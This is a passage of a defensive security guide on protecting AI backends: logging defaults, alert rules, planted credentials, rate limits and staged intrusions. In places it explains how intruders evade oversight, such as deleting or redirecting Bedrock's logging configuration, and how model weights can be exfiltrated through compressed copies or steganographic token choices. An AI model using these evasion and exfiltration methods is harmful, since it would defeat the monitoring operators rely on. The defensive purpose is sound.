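Researchers broke several of these protections in 2025. Battering RAM used a $50 circuit board between the processor and its memory to get past Intel's and AMD's encryption on machines with DDR4 memory. TEE.fail used a similar method on newer DDR5 machines, with equipment that cost under $1,000, and extracted the keys that sign attestations. With those keys, an attacker could make an unprotected machine look protected, including one with an NVIDIA GPU. Intel and AMD replied that these products aren't meant to stop attacks that require physical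 access to the hardware. AMD did release fixes for RMPocalypse, an attack that needed only control of the host's software.

The makers' position is consistent, but it doesn't cover data centre technicians, who are among the people a customer might most want to exclude. Confidential computing still protects against a remote intruder who has taken over the host, and against an administrator who works only through software. The customer depends on the operator's locks, cameras and staff checks for protection against people in the building.

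These designs also make a service harder to run. If one request in 100,000 fails in an unusual way, the example deployment has 20 such failures a day, and its engineers could no longer read the prompts that caused them. They would have to reproduce each fault with invented prompts or ask the user for an example. Abuse detection has to run inside the protected environment and report only a category or a count, so staff can't check whether a flagged user did anything wrong. The benefit is that the company would have no 360 GB prompt log that could leak. This may be worthwhile for a service that handles medical or legal questions, but probably not for one still fixing basic faults.

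### What the laboratories promise about weights

In 2024, the research organisation RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which sorts defences into five levels by the attackers they should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
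| SL5 | Those states' top-priority operations |

RAND also recommended keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems and letting fewer people access them. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework adopted RAND's security levels in 2025, recommending SL2 for some dangerous capabilities and up to SL4 for models that could automate AI research. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework doesn't use them, but it requires stronger security once a model reaches "High" capability.

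Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The standard includes two-person approval for access to weights and a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Such a limit works because weights are large compared with ordinary traffic. The example deployment sends out 4 GB of answers a day. If the company capped all outgoing data at 10 GB a day, a thief could use the remaining 6 GB and would need more than 23 days to take the 140 GB model, instead of 19 minutes. That is longer than the 14-day median dwell time in Mandiant's survey, so the company would have a reasonable chance of noticing in time.

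The companies set these standards themselves and revise them often, so customers should check the current version and its exceptions. Shortly before Anthropic's standard took effect, the company changed its policy to exclude sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard covers. It defined this group to include employees who can request time-limited access to systems that process the weights.

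## Deciding what to log and protecting the logs

A company needs an audit log to find out which files an employee, or a thief with an employee's login, has opened. It usually needs several, because each machine or service records only its own part of an intrusion.

### What each layer records

The table covers eight layers of an AI backend. Container orchestration software, such as Kubernetes, starts and stops containers across many machines.

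| Layer | What a record contains | Theft it would reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model requests | Time, key, model and token counts, sometimes the text | LLMjacking | Any theft that sends no request to the model |
| Gateway administration | Who created, changed or deleted a key, team or setting | An intruder creating a key for later use | Theft of keys from the gateway's memory or database |
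| Database queries | Account, time and query, sometimes the number of rows | Somebody copying the whole prompt log | Copying of the database's files or backups |
| Storage buckets | Account, address, file and time | Copying of weights or training data | Copying from a server's own disk |
| Host processes | New programs, and often file changes and connections | A gateway starting a command shell | Code running inside an existing program |
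| Container orchestration | Who started or changed a container, or read a stored secret | An unapproved job with access to data | Orders sent directly to the Docker socket |
| Network flows | Addresses, ports, times and bytes | 140 GB going to an unfamiliar address | What the data was, and thefts of a few kilobytes |
| Identity systems | Logins, new tokens, and changes to accounts and roles | A login from an unfamiliar place | Use of a stolen key from its usual machine |

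Suppose a thief uses a researcher's stolen login to copy the example deployment's model. The identity system records the login, the storage service records a read of the 140 GB file, and the network log records 140 GB going to an outside address. With only the identity log, the company would have to assume the thief took everything the researcher could open. With only the network log, it would know that a lot of data had left but not which data. The log of model requests would contain nothing about this theft, though it is probably the one most companies set up first because it also helps with billing and debugging.

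Some thefts leave a trace in only one or two layers. An inference server typically copies the weights to its own disk when it starts, so an intruder on that server can take them without accessing the storage bucket. The bucket's log then shows only the server's normal read, so the company has to rely on the host and network logs.

Investigators can combine these records only if they share a field, such as a request number or at least an accurate timestamp. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers models from many companies through its Bedrock service. According to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*, a full Bedrock record contains the request number, the calling account, the model, the token counts, and up to 100 KB each of the request and the answer. Longer texts are stored in separate files.

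Google Cloud's *Enable Data Access audit logs*, a guide for the platform formerly called Vertex AI, explains that Google records the caller's identity and address in one log and the prompt in another, with neither log containing both. The example deployment handles about 23 requests a second, so an investigator who matched the two logs by time alone would often have about two dozen possible matches for each prompt.

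A gateway makes attribution harder still, because the provider's log lists the gateway's account as the caller for every request. Only the gateway can match each request to a user or team, so it has to log that match along with the provider's request ID. Bedrock lets callers attach labels such as a team name, but a thief with the gateway's key can attach any label.

### What the cloud providers leave off

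Many breaches probably go unrecorded because nobody turned on the log that would have shown them. Cloud providers usually record changes to a system by default but not reads of its contents, which are far more numerous. CloudTrail, AWS's audit log, automatically records "management events", such as a change to a bucket's settings, but not "data events", such as a read of a file in the bucket. AWS's security recommendation *WKLD.07* advises customers to log data events for any bucket with sensitive data. With the default settings, an intruder could copy the example deployment's whole training store, and CloudTrail wouldn't record which files they copied.

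The table gives the defaults on AWS and Google Cloud, with the date of the documentation. S3 is AWS's bucket storage, and CloudWatch is its log service. Applications reach Bedrock through one of two addresses, bedrock-runtime or the newer bedrock-mantle.

| Service | What the log covers | Default | Setting | Price | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock | Prompts and answers | Off | Model invocation logging | Storage, or about $0.50 per GB in CloudWatch | 2 September |
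| Bedrock (bedrock-runtime) | Calls, without text | On | None needed | First copy free | 13 June |
| Bedrock (bedrock-mantle) | Calls, without text | Off | CloudTrail data events | $0.10 per 100,000 events | 13 June |
| S3 | Reads of files | Off | CloudTrail data events | $0.10 per 100,000 events | 12 August |
| S3 | Requests to a bucket | Off | Server access logging | Storage, or CloudWatch rates | 21 August |
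| Google's AI platform | Calls, without text | Off | Data Access audit logs | $0.50 per GiB after the first 50 GiB a month | 17 November |
| Google's AI platform | Prompts and answers | Off | Request-response logging, for each model | BigQuery rates | 17 November |
| Google Cloud Storage | Reads of files | Off | Data Access audit logs | $0.50 per GiB after the first 50 GiB a month | 10 September |

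The prices, which AWS and Google Cloud published in July 2026, are low enough that cost is rarely a good reason to leave the logs off. Recording the example deployment's 50,000 daily reads on S3 would cost 5 cents a day, or about $18 a year. Recording its 2 million daily requests would cost $2 a day if they all went through bedrock-mantle. The bill can grow when a training job reads a dataset stored as many small files. Ten million files would add $10 for each pass through the data, but the company can limit logging to chosen buckets or folders.

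Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's hosted version of OpenAI's models, followed the same pattern in 2025. Azure recorded changes to resources by default, but it didn't record model calls or reads of stored files until the customer created a "diagnostic setting" for that resource. Even then, it logged the size and timing of each call but not the prompt or answer, so a company that wanted the text had to capture it at its own gateway. Azure charged by the volume of logs. Microsoft may have changed these defaults since, and an engineer can check them in each resource's diagnostic settings.

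On S3, the company can log file reads with CloudTrail, server access logs, or both. AWS's *Logging options for Amazon S3* recommends CloudTrail, which delivers data events about every five minutes and lets customers check whether anyone has altered a log file. Server access logs arrive within a few hours and have no such check. AWS's *Logging requests with server access logging* warns that they are not "a complete accounting of all requests" and that some records may never arrive, so a missing line is weak evidence that nobody read a file. Server access logs are a useful supplement because they include file sizes and failed logins, which CloudTrail leaves out.

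A company can turn on logging and still miss requests. Bedrock's prompt logging is set separately for each region, so a company that turns it on only where its own applications run won't record the text of a thief's requests in another region. This logging also doesn't cover Bedrock's newer endpoint, bedrock-mantle. AWS's *Monitor bedrock-mantle API calls using CloudTrail* adds that searches and alerts written for the older endpoint won't find bedrock-mantle's records. A company should block bedrock-mantle if it doesn't use it. Otherwise, it should turn on CloudTrail data events and record any text it needs at its own gateway.

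Google Cloud supports request-response logging for Anthropic's models only on regional endpoints, not on the global one. Calls made with an "express mode" key, which Google offers as a quick way to start, leave no audit log that the customer can see, so these keys are unsuitable for production.

Google Cloud's platform-wide guide, also titled *Enable Data Access audit logs*, explains that an administrator can exempt an account from these logs. The console still shows logging as on, and only a number in another column indicates the exemption. Turning the logs on for the whole organisation stops individual projects from turning them off, but a project can still add exemptions. Any review of the settings should therefore include the exemption list.

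### Intruders who check the logging settings

In May 2024, the cloud security company Sysdig described intruders who had stolen cloud credentials and were testing them on ten AI services. They ran no real prompts and did only enough to learn what each credential could do. Where possible, they also looked up the logging settings. Sysdig found signs that the intruders were using OAI Reverse Proxy, a program that gives many people access to a pool of keys. The program rejects any AWS key that has prompt logging turned on, for the sake of "privacy".

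At that stage, logging seems to have deterred some thieves, because intruders who found it turned on left the credentials alone. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024), published four months later, reported that some had started deleting the logging configuration instead. This stopped the recording of prompts and answers, but CloudTrail still recorded each call and the model it used. The intruders also began using a new AWS interface, Converse, within 30 days of its announcement. CloudTrail recorded those calls under a different name, so an alert for only the old name would have missed them.

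Intruders were still checking whether prompt logging was off in November 2025. *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) describes an intruder who found credentials in public buckets that held documents for AI models. After gaining administrator rights, the intruder confirmed that Bedrock's prompt logging was off and then used at least nine models. The owner could learn from CloudTrail which models the intruder used, but not what the intruder asked them. The intruder also spread the work over 19 identities and changed network address with each request, so an investigator who followed a single account or address would have seen only part of the intrusion.

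Sysdig, which sells detection software, has not said how often intruders check the model invocation logging settings, but it notes that some don't. CloudTrail records the check as GetModelInvocationLoggingConfiguration. Few people have a legitimate reason to look up these settings, so a lookup by an unfamiliar account is an early sign of trouble and may appear before the intruder has run any prompts.

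Other intruders destroy records that already exist. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026) says that sophisticated state-backed groups and nearly all major ransomware gangs interfere with evidence by deleting logs, snapshots (copies of a machine's disk) and core dumps (copies of a program's memory). For example, Storm-0501 deleted data and backups on Azure while stealing data, and the Akira gang uninstalled security software.

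None of Google's examples is specifically about an AI backend. A ransomware gang that destroys backups wants its victim to notice eventually, whereas an intruder who wants to stay hidden has more reason to remove a few log entries than to wipe a whole system. But the same permissions allow both, so protections against one also help against the other.

Evidence can also disappear without an intruder deleting it. Google estimates that investigators lose all the data in a machine's memory if someone restarts the machine or automatic scaling shuts it down. Inference servers often scale this way because GPUs are too expensive to leave idle, so a server that ran an intruder's code may be gone within hours. Each server should send its logs elsewhere as it writes them, and an alert should trigger a snapshot before the server shuts down. A snapshot of an inference server may contain the weights and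 users' prompts, so it needs the same protection as the originals.

### Putting logs beyond an intruder's reach

The most useful protection is to keep logs in a separate cloud account, where production systems can add records but can't read, change or delete them. An intruder who becomes administrator of the backend still can't access the records already stored there. Different people should administer the two accounts, because otherwise one stolen login may open both.

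On AWS, CloudTrail can deliver logs to a bucket in another account, but Bedrock can store its record of prompts only in the same account and region. S3's server access logs have a similar restriction unless the company sends them through CloudWatch. The company therefore needs a program to copy these logs to another account, and an intruder can delete any that haven't been copied yet. The intruder in Brucato and Clark's case became an administrator within eight minutes, so hourly copying could easily have been too late to save the records of the break-in.

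The log account should use write-once storage, which keeps files from being deleted or overwritten until a set date. In the strictest mode of AWS's version, Object Lock, even the account's owner can't shorten that period. AWS doesn't allow a default lock on a bucket that receives server access logs directly, so those logs need a second copy in a locked bucket. The lock also keeps the company from deleting data logged by mistake, such as a customer's medical history, before the set date. Write-once storage therefore suits metadata (the facts about a request without its text) much better than prompts.

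A hash chain makes any missing or altered log file easy to detect. Every hour, CloudTrail can produce a signed summary that contains the hash of each new log file and a link to the previous summary. If an intruder deletes a summary, the next one points to a missing file. A company can do the same for its gateway logs by including the previous batch's hash in each new batch and sending the latest hash to the log account.

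These measures protect a record only after it has left the machine that wrote it. The intruders at the LiteLLM gateway ran code inside the gateway's process, so they could have made the gateway write false records or none. Investigators should compare the records such a log contains from the moment of entry onward with a log that the intruder didn't control.

Comparing the gateway's log with the provider's record of calls is a good way to find calls that bypassed the gateway. If a thief tests a stolen key 120 times by calling the provider directly, those calls appear in the provider's log but not in the gateway's, and comparing request numbers would identify all of them. Retries and timeouts also cause some mismatches, so staff need a few weeks to learn what a normal difference looks like.

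The company also needs an alert for any change to the logging settings. The detection.fyi rule *AWS Bedrock Model Invocation Logging Disabled or Modified* covers both deletion of Bedrock's logging configuration and changes that redirect the logs to another bucket. Redirection is harder to notice because logging stays on while the records go to the intruder instead of the company. According to the rule's description, this one change can disable every other alert that depends on those logs.

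Palo Alto Networks rates its alert for the deletion as "low" severity by default. That seems too low for a company whose logging settings change perhaps twice a year. Somebody should get a call about any change that doesn't match an approved request. A company can also let only its deployment system make such changes, and require a second person's approval before anyone clears a log, as Google recommends.

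Logging can also stop without any change of settings, for instance when a disk fills up or a password expires. The log account should therefore raise an alert when records stop arriving. The example deployment produces about 7,000 request records every five minutes on average, so five minutes without any means that something is wrong. For logs that receive records less often, a program can read a harmless file every ten minutes and check that a record of the read reaches the log account. The alert has to allow for normal delays, and S3's server access logs arrive too slowly and irregularly for this method.

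### Prompt text as evidence and as loot

Logs are worth stealing. The intruder in Brucato and Clark's case took CloudWatch logs and CloudTrail events along with other data, and DeepSeek's exposed database was a collection of logs. Whether to log prompt text is therefore the hardest decision, because prompts can help an investigation but are also among the most sensitive data an AI service holds.

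The example deployment handles 12 GB of text a day, or about 4.4 TB a year. A metadata record with the time, request number, user, key, address, model, token counts and result might take 500 bytes. At 2 million requests a day, that comes to 1 GB a day, or 365 GB a year. At $0.50 per gigabyte, writing the text to a log service would cost about $2,190 a year and the metadata about $183. Few companies of this size would base the decision on a $2,000 difference, so the choice depends mainly on how useful the text would be to investigators and how much a leak would harm customers.

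Logged text can reveal things that metadata can't. In 2024, some of the thieves Sysdig watched hadn't checked for logging, so its researchers could read their prompts. About 95% were role-play, but one of the others contained enough detail for Sysdig to place its writer at a university in Russia. Metadata would have shown only heavy use of expensive models. A company can also search the text for credentials that users pasted into their prompts, so it knows which ones to replace after a breach. If an intruder copied prompts as they passed through an inference server, the company could use the stored text to tell each affected customer exactly what their prompts contained.

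For most data thefts, though, the logged text shows only what the thief could have taken. The evidence that a theft happened comes from records of reads and logins, which contain no prompts. If the example deployment stored no text, a thief who reached its prompt log would get no conversations, and there would be far less to investigate. A large part of the argument for keeping text is that it helps the company measure its losses, but those losses happen because the company kept the text.

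Metadata can also be sensitive, since it can reveal that a particular person used a legal or medical service at two in the morning. Google Cloud's *Access Gemini Enterprise usage audit logs with Cloud Logging* marks the user's time zone and precise location as sensitive, along with question and answer text, but marks most identifiers as not sensitive. AWS warns that CloudTrail stores word for word the labels that callers attach to bedrock-mantle requests, so a programmer who puts a customer's name in a label also puts it in a log that the company may keep for years.

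The company can keep all the text, keep it for a shorter time, keep only some of it, or keep none. The table shows the volume for each option at the example deployment. Every option includes a year of metadata.

| Text kept | Text in storage | Total with metadata | Text of a request from 20 days ago |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, for a year | 4,380 GB | 4,745 GB | Available |
| All, for 30 days | 360 GB | 725 GB | Available |
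| All, for 7 days | 84 GB | 449 GB | Gone |
| A random 1%, for 30 days | 3.6 GB | 369 GB | Available for 1 request in 100 |
| None | 0 GB | 365 GB | Never stored |

Sampling is more useful for investigating large thefts than small ones or single conversations. If a thief made 800,000 calls, as in the flood described earlier, a 1% sample would contain about 8,000 of their prompts, enough to show what they were doing. If the thief made only 120 calls, there is a 30% chance that the sample would contain none of them. If a customer asks whether a particular conversation leaked, the sample will almost never be enough to tell.

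Redaction removes names, credentials and similar details before the gateway writes the text. This reduces the harm from a leak, but filters make mistakes. Suppose one request in 1,000 at the example deployment contains a credential and the filter catches 99% of them. It would still miss 20 a day, so a 30-day log would contain 600 working credentials, compared with 60,000 without the filter. Redaction can also remove details an investigator needs. To preserve some of that information, the filter can replace a credential with its type and a keyed hash, which nobody can reproduce without a secret key. Staff can then check whether a particular credential appeared in the log, but nobody can recover it from the log alone.

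Encryption can let the gateway write log entries that it can't read back. The gateway encrypts each entry with a public key, and the matching private key stays in the log account, where two people must agree to use it. An intruder inside the gateway could still copy new prompts as they arrived but couldn't read the previous 30 days of logs. For approved support requests, the company would need a small service that decrypts one conversation at a time.

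A business like the example deployment could sensibly start by keeping redacted and encrypted text for 7 to 30 days, and metadata for much longer. It can shorten the period for text as faults in the service become rarer.

### How long to keep each log

If a company keeps logs for 30 days and discovers an intrusion 90 days after it began, the logs can't show when the intruder got in. The oldest record is from day 60 of the intrusion, by which time the intruder may look like an ordinary user. An investigator could easily mistake the first suspicious record for the break-in itself. The company might then restore its servers from a backup made on day 50, believing it was clean, and reinstall the intruder's hidden code.

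Standard retention periods are too short to cover many espionage intrusions. AWS's free event history covers 90 days of management events, and Google's logging price includes up to 30 days of storage, but Mandiant found that espionage intrusions went undetected for a median of 122 days. Google's report mentions one intrusion that went undetected for at least 18 months and another that lasted more than two years, so even a year of logs would have missed the start of both.

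Keeping metadata for three years would cover those cases. The example deployment would accumulate 1,095 GB in that time, which would cost about $25 a month to store at 2.3 cents per gigabyte a month. Records of file reads and logins take up much less space. If each of the 50,000 daily reads produced a 1 KB record, three years of them would come to about 55 GB. File-read and login records are also the most likely to show when a data theft began, so a company cutting storage costs should delete them last.

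The same argument doesn't apply to the text of conversations, because a three-year archive would give an intruder 13 TB to copy, and most investigations need only the part that the intruder could reach. Legal duties to keep or delete records may also set limits. Whatever periods the company chooses, somebody must be able to pause automatic deletion as soon as staff suspect an intrusion. With a 30-day limit, staff lose the oldest remaining day of evidence for each day they spend deciding whether the suspicion is serious.

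## Turning logs into alerts and testing them

An alert rule is a condition that a program checks against new log entries, notifying somebody when it holds. The simplest rules match known bad addresses or file hashes. They raise few false alarms, but they stop working as soon as an intruder rents a new server. In *M-Trends 2026*, a summary of Mandiant's yearly survey, Kutscher (2026) advises companies to rely more on rules about behaviour, such as an unusual bulk download.

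### Five kinds of alert

The table lists five behaviours worth an alert in an AI backend. Each rule has innocent triggers and misses some thefts.

| Behaviour | Log it needs | Common innocent cause | Theft it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gateway starts a command shell | Host processes | An engineer fixing a fault | Code running inside the gateway's own process |
| A process reads its own stored secrets after start-up | Host processes | A maintenance script | Keys copied as customers enter them |
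| A service account reads a store it has never used | Storage or database | A new project | Theft through an account that reads the store every day |
| Data goes to an unfamiliar address, or in unusual amounts | Network flows | A new supplier | A few kilobytes sent to an approved address |
| Somebody uses a planted false credential | Identity system | A security scanner | Theft by someone who never tries the credential |

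Whether a behaviour is suspicious depends on the machine. A shell process is a warning sign on a gateway but routine on a Kestra worker, so the worker's alert rule has to detect unexpected workflows instead.

The third rule needs a record of normal behaviour. Suppose the example deployment has 30 service accounts and ten data stores. Of the 300 possible pairs of account and store, perhaps 40 are in regular use. A program records those 40 and raises an alert when a new pair appears. If engineers set up two new connections a week, the rule produces two false alarms a week, which one person can easily check. But if an intruder was reading a store while the program was recording normal pairs, the program will have recorded the intruder's pair as normal too.

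The same idea works for credentials. Elastic, which sells detection software, has rules that flag when a cloud key is first used from a new address or when a token is used from several addresses. It recommends pairing these with rules that detect the theft of secrets on the server, because the theft and the later use of the stolen credentials appear in different logs.

When a rule raises too many alerts, staff often exempt a program they trust. Elastic advises against exempting a whole program and everything it starts, since an intruder who takes over that program inherits the exemption. A build server that installs packages all day can be exempt from alerts about package installation, but it should still trigger an alert if it reads cloud credentials.

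### The logic of Microsoft's queries

A hunting query is a search that an analyst runs over stored records. A company can also schedule it as an alert rule. Microsoft published ten hunting queries with its account of the LiteLLM, RAGFlow and Kestra intrusions.

One query covers gateways that start other programs. It returns a record only if the parent process has LiteLLM, RAGFlow or Kestra in its command line, the new program is a shell, downloader or Python interpreter, and the new command contains a term linked to secrets, downloads or encoding. Microsoft considers this the earliest useful sign in the LiteLLM case.

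The third condition removes many false alarms, but it also makes the query miss some real signs of intrusion. The query returns nothing if an intruder opens a shell and only lists files, or if the operator starts LiteLLM through a script with a different name. A company should check its gateway's name in the records before relying on the query.

Another query finds commands that read the environment of a container's main process, where the LiteLLM intruders found their first keys. A third finds commands that use ordinary text tools to search for secrets. The command must contain a search tool, a relevant place to search, such as a settings file, and a sensitive word, such as "password", because any one of these alone would match many harmless commands.

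These queries search the text of commands, not what the programs then do. The LiteLLM intruders passed their Python code on the command line, where it was visible. If they had saved the same code as a file, the record might have shown only the file's name. The RAGFlow hook started no new programs when it copied keys, so only the query for known bad addresses could have matched its traffic, and that query would have missed a new address.

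Microsoft warns that a single match may be ordinary administration and recommends combining matches over time and across different kinds of records. At Hugging Face in July 2026, connecting signals from separate rules required an AI triage system.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose an intruder is responsible for 20 of the example deployment's 50,000 daily reads. A rule that catches 90% of the intruder's reads will flag 18 of them. If it also flags 0.1% of legitimate reads, it will raise 50 false alerts, so only 26% of the 68 alerts will point to the intruder. At ten minutes per alert, checking them all would take more than 11 hours a day.

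The company could instead raise an alert only when a read comes with a second signal, such as a login from a new address. Suppose that signal accompanies 80% of hostile reads and 1% of innocent ones.

| Rule | True alerts | False alerts | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First signal only | 18 | 50 | 26% |
| Both signals, if independent | 14.4 | 0.5 | 97% |
| Both signals, if 30% of the first signal's false alerts also show the second | 14.4 | 15 | 49% |

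The 97% figure assumes that the two signals are independent, so an innocent read that shows the first signal is no more likely than any other innocent read to show the second. That assumption is optimistic because one innocent event often causes both signals. For example, when engineers move a training job to a new cluster, its account reads unfamiliar files from an unfamiliar address. The last row shows how quickly the benefit shrinks when the signals are not independent.

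Signals from different layers tend to be closer to independent than signals from the same layer. For example, a new project can lead an account to read a new dataset, but it wouldn't cause the gateway to start a shell.

Hostile reads aren't independent of each other either. All 20 may come from one intruder, so the company needs only one of them to trigger an alert. But an intruder who works from the victim's usual machine may avoid the second signal on every read. "80% detection" could therefore mean that the rule flags every read by four intruders out of five and none by the fifth.

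The calculation also assumes that an intruder is present every day. If one is present for only 14 days a year, the first signal alone produces about 250 true alerts and 18,250 false ones, so about 1% are real. If the two signals are independent, requiring both would produce about 200 true alerts and 180 false ones. After months of checking false alerts, an analyst may dismiss the first real one.

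Before turning on a rule, the company should run it over the last 30 days of logs to see how many alerts it would have raised. It can group alerts by account, so that 18 alerts about one stolen login reach the analyst as one case. It can also keep weak signals in a searchable record without triggering an alert.

This conflicts somewhat with Kutscher's advice to treat low-impact alerts as critical, which he bases on how quickly intruders now pass their access to other groups. Both approaches are possible if a program responds to weak signals with small, reversible steps. It can take a snapshot of the server or block its connections to new addresses for an hour, while a person decides whether to shut the server down.

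### Planted credentials

A planted credential avoids most false alarms because nobody has a legitimate reason to use it. The company creates a key that looks real but has no permissions, puts it where a thief would look, and raises an alert whenever somebody tries it. Good places include the gateway's environment, its table of virtual keys, an old notebook and the prompt log. Each place should have its own key, as with the fake keys sent to suppliers.

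In the case Read and McCarthy followed, a decoy key planted among the stolen ones would probably have triggered an alert when the thieves first tested the keys, four days before the surge in calls.

The number of planted keys matters if thieves test only some of the keys they steal. Suppose the example deployment adds five false keys to the 100 real ones in its gateway's database. A thief who copies all 105 and tries ten at random has a 40% chance of trying at least one false key, and a thief who tries 50 has a 96% chance.

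A security scanner or a curious employee may still occasionally cause a false alarm by trying a planted key. The people who handle alerts should therefore have the list of planted keys, but it should not be stored anywhere on the backend. The system that receives the key must also log failed logins, or the attempt will leave no record.

To catch thieves who never try a key, the company can plant a file that no job needs in the training store and raise an alert if anyone opens it. Backup programs will open it too, so the rule has to exempt the backup account, which then needs a separate rule.

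### Slowing the theft of weights

At one gigabit per second, a thief can copy the example deployment's 140 GB model in 19 minutes. If the deployment checks its network totals once an hour, the thief may finish before the first check. Even with a check every five minutes, 37.5 GB could leave before the first alert.

That may be enough for a usable copy. A thief can reduce the precision of the weights before sending them, as operators do to run a model on cheaper machines. At 4 bits per parameter instead of 16, the 70-billion-parameter model takes up 35 GB and can be sent in less than five minutes. The copy will probably perform slightly worse than the original, but many thieves would accept that.

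An alert alone is therefore too slow, so the network also needs a rate limit like the one in Anthropic's security standard. Equipment outside the inference server has to enforce the limit, because an intruder on the server could remove a limit set there. The table shows how long it would take to transfer each copy out under two daily caps, given that the company's normal answers already use 4 GB a day.

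| Daily cap | Left for a thief | Full 140 GB model | Reduced 35 GB copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 GB | 6 GB | 23 days | 6 days |
| 5 GB | 1 GB | 140 days | 35 days |

With the looser cap, the reduced copy would be out well before Mandiant's clients typically discovered an intruder, which took a median of 14 days. The tighter cap gives more time to detect the theft, but the service would stop answering customers on any day with 25% more traffic than usual. A company can avoid this trade-off by setting a separate limit for each destination, generous for the gateway and close to zero for other addresses.

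An intruder could then try to send the weights out through the gateway, inside the answers to users. Even if the weights replaced all 4 GB of the normal daily answers, sending the full model would take at least 35 days, and users would receive gibberish. An intruder who wanted to stay hidden would have to send the weights much more slowly.

### Checking answers against a trusted re-run

An intruder who controls the server can hide stolen data in a language model's answers, a technique called steganography. The model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the server picks one using a random number. The intruder can replace the random number with stolen data, for instance by choosing between two equally likely tokens to send a 0 or a 1. The answer still reads naturally, and an accomplice who sent the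 prompt can decode it.

If this method carries one bit per token and a 2 KB answer has about 500 tokens, each answer carries about 62 bytes of the model. The example deployment's 2 million daily answers would carry 125 MB, so leaking the full model would take about three years, even if the accomplice could collect every answer. The risk is small for a company of that size, but a provider with a thousand times the traffic could lose a model of the same size in little more than a day.

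*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking the model's answers. In the basic version, a trusted machine runs the same prompt through the same model with the same random numbers and compares the tokens with those in the original answer. If computers always did the arithmetic identically, any difference would be a sign of tampering.

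Uncompromised servers sometimes produce different outputs from the same input. GPUs round their results, and the rounding depends on the hardware and on which requests the server processes together. When two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one the server outputs. Rinberg and colleagues describe which variations are legitimate and offer two ways to estimate them, so that the checking machine can flag tokens that legitimate variation is unlikely to explain. They tested the method on models with 3 to 30 billion parameters and concluded that strong protection adds little to a provider's costs. The example deployment's model is more than twice the size of the largest they tested.

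They also prove that their framework can limit this kind of theft, under stated assumptions about which parts of the system are trustworthy. A re-run is only useful if the intruder controls neither the checking machine nor its copy of the model. The checking machine also needs an accurate record of each prompt and answer, and random numbers the intruder couldn't choose. A company could have the gateway issue the random numbers and record the answers, but an intruder who also controlled the gateway would defeat the check.

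The trusted machine needs to re-run only a sample of the answers. At one bit per token, stealing the full model would take more than 2 billion answers, so a 1% sample would include over 20 million of them. The check can also be useful without blocking all hidden data. If it limited an intruder's hidden data to 0.5% of the volume of answers, the example deployment would lose 20 MB a day, and stealing the full model would take 19 years.

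Repeating a test makes a false alarm more likely. If a daily test has a 1% chance of flagging an honest server, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 97%. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) uses a kind of test designed for continuous monitoring. The test works like a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against the server's honesty, winning money only when the server's answers look suspicious. If the server is honest, the chance that the gambler ever reaches $1,000 is at most one in 1,000, no matter how often someone checks the total.

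These checks cover only data that leaves in the model's answers, so the company still needs a firewall on every other route. They also protect small secrets poorly. At one bit per token, a 50-byte key fits into a single answer, and checking a 1% sample of answers would miss it 99% of the time.

### Staging an intrusion

A rule that has never raised an alert may be broken, or it may have had nothing to detect. A company can find out by staging an intrusion. A trusted tester carries out harmless versions of an intruder's actions on the real backend, without warning the staff who handle alerts, and records the time of each action. Afterwards, the company checks whether a log recorded each action, whether an alert followed, and when someone read the alert and cut off the tester's access.

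The table shows invented results for the example deployment, with times counted from the tester's action.

| Staged action | Log entry | Alert | Somebody read it | Access cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start a shell from the gateway and search for secrets | 1 minute | 2 minutes | 25 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Read a dataset with an account that never uses it | 5 minutes | 9 minutes | 3 hours | 5 hours |
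| Send 10 GB of random data to an outside address | 1 minute | None | Never | Never |
| Try a planted credential | 1 minute | 1 minute | 10 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Turn off prompt logging in an unused region | 5 minutes | 6 minutes | Next day | Next day |

The company noticed four of the five actions, but it only once cut off access within the 19 minutes it takes to copy the full model. The log already recorded the data transfer, so the company needs to add a rule that raises an alert for it. The rule for changes to the logging settings worked, but nobody read the alert until the next day.

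The tester should use random data in place of real weights, and a manager who knows about the test should be able to stop it. Staff must treat any suspicious event that isn't on the tester's list as real, since an actual intruder could be active at the same time. Some tests should take place at night or on a weekend.

A company that notices all ten of its staged actions could still have a true detection rate as low as 74%, because at that rate it would get a perfect score about one time in 20. A program can repeat simple tests every week. This is useful because software updates can silently break detection rules, for example by renaming a process that a rule identifies by its old name.

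### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic

In October 2026, researchers from Cathedral, a security start-up whose founders came from the US Department of Government Efficiency, got into Anthropic's internal systems through a programme that pays people to find security flaws. According to Cathedral's draft report, described in *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026), flaws in other companies' business software gave the start-up's AI agents routes to Slack messages, job offers, salary figures and transcripts of meetings within 12 hours.

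Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had reached a "limited set" of sales, human resources and IT systems, which held business contacts and some basic user account records. It said they had not reached users' conversations, source code or weights, and that they had first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. Both accounts could be true if Cathedral counted only the time after it turned to the outside software.

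Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, quotes Anthropic's spokesperson as saying, "Our monitoring flagged some of Cathedral's activity before they reported it to us". Anthropic shut off the access the same day and said it had no evidence that anyone else had used the flaws. The statement doesn't specify how much of the activity was flagged, and a same-day response may still come after an agent has read the data it targeted.

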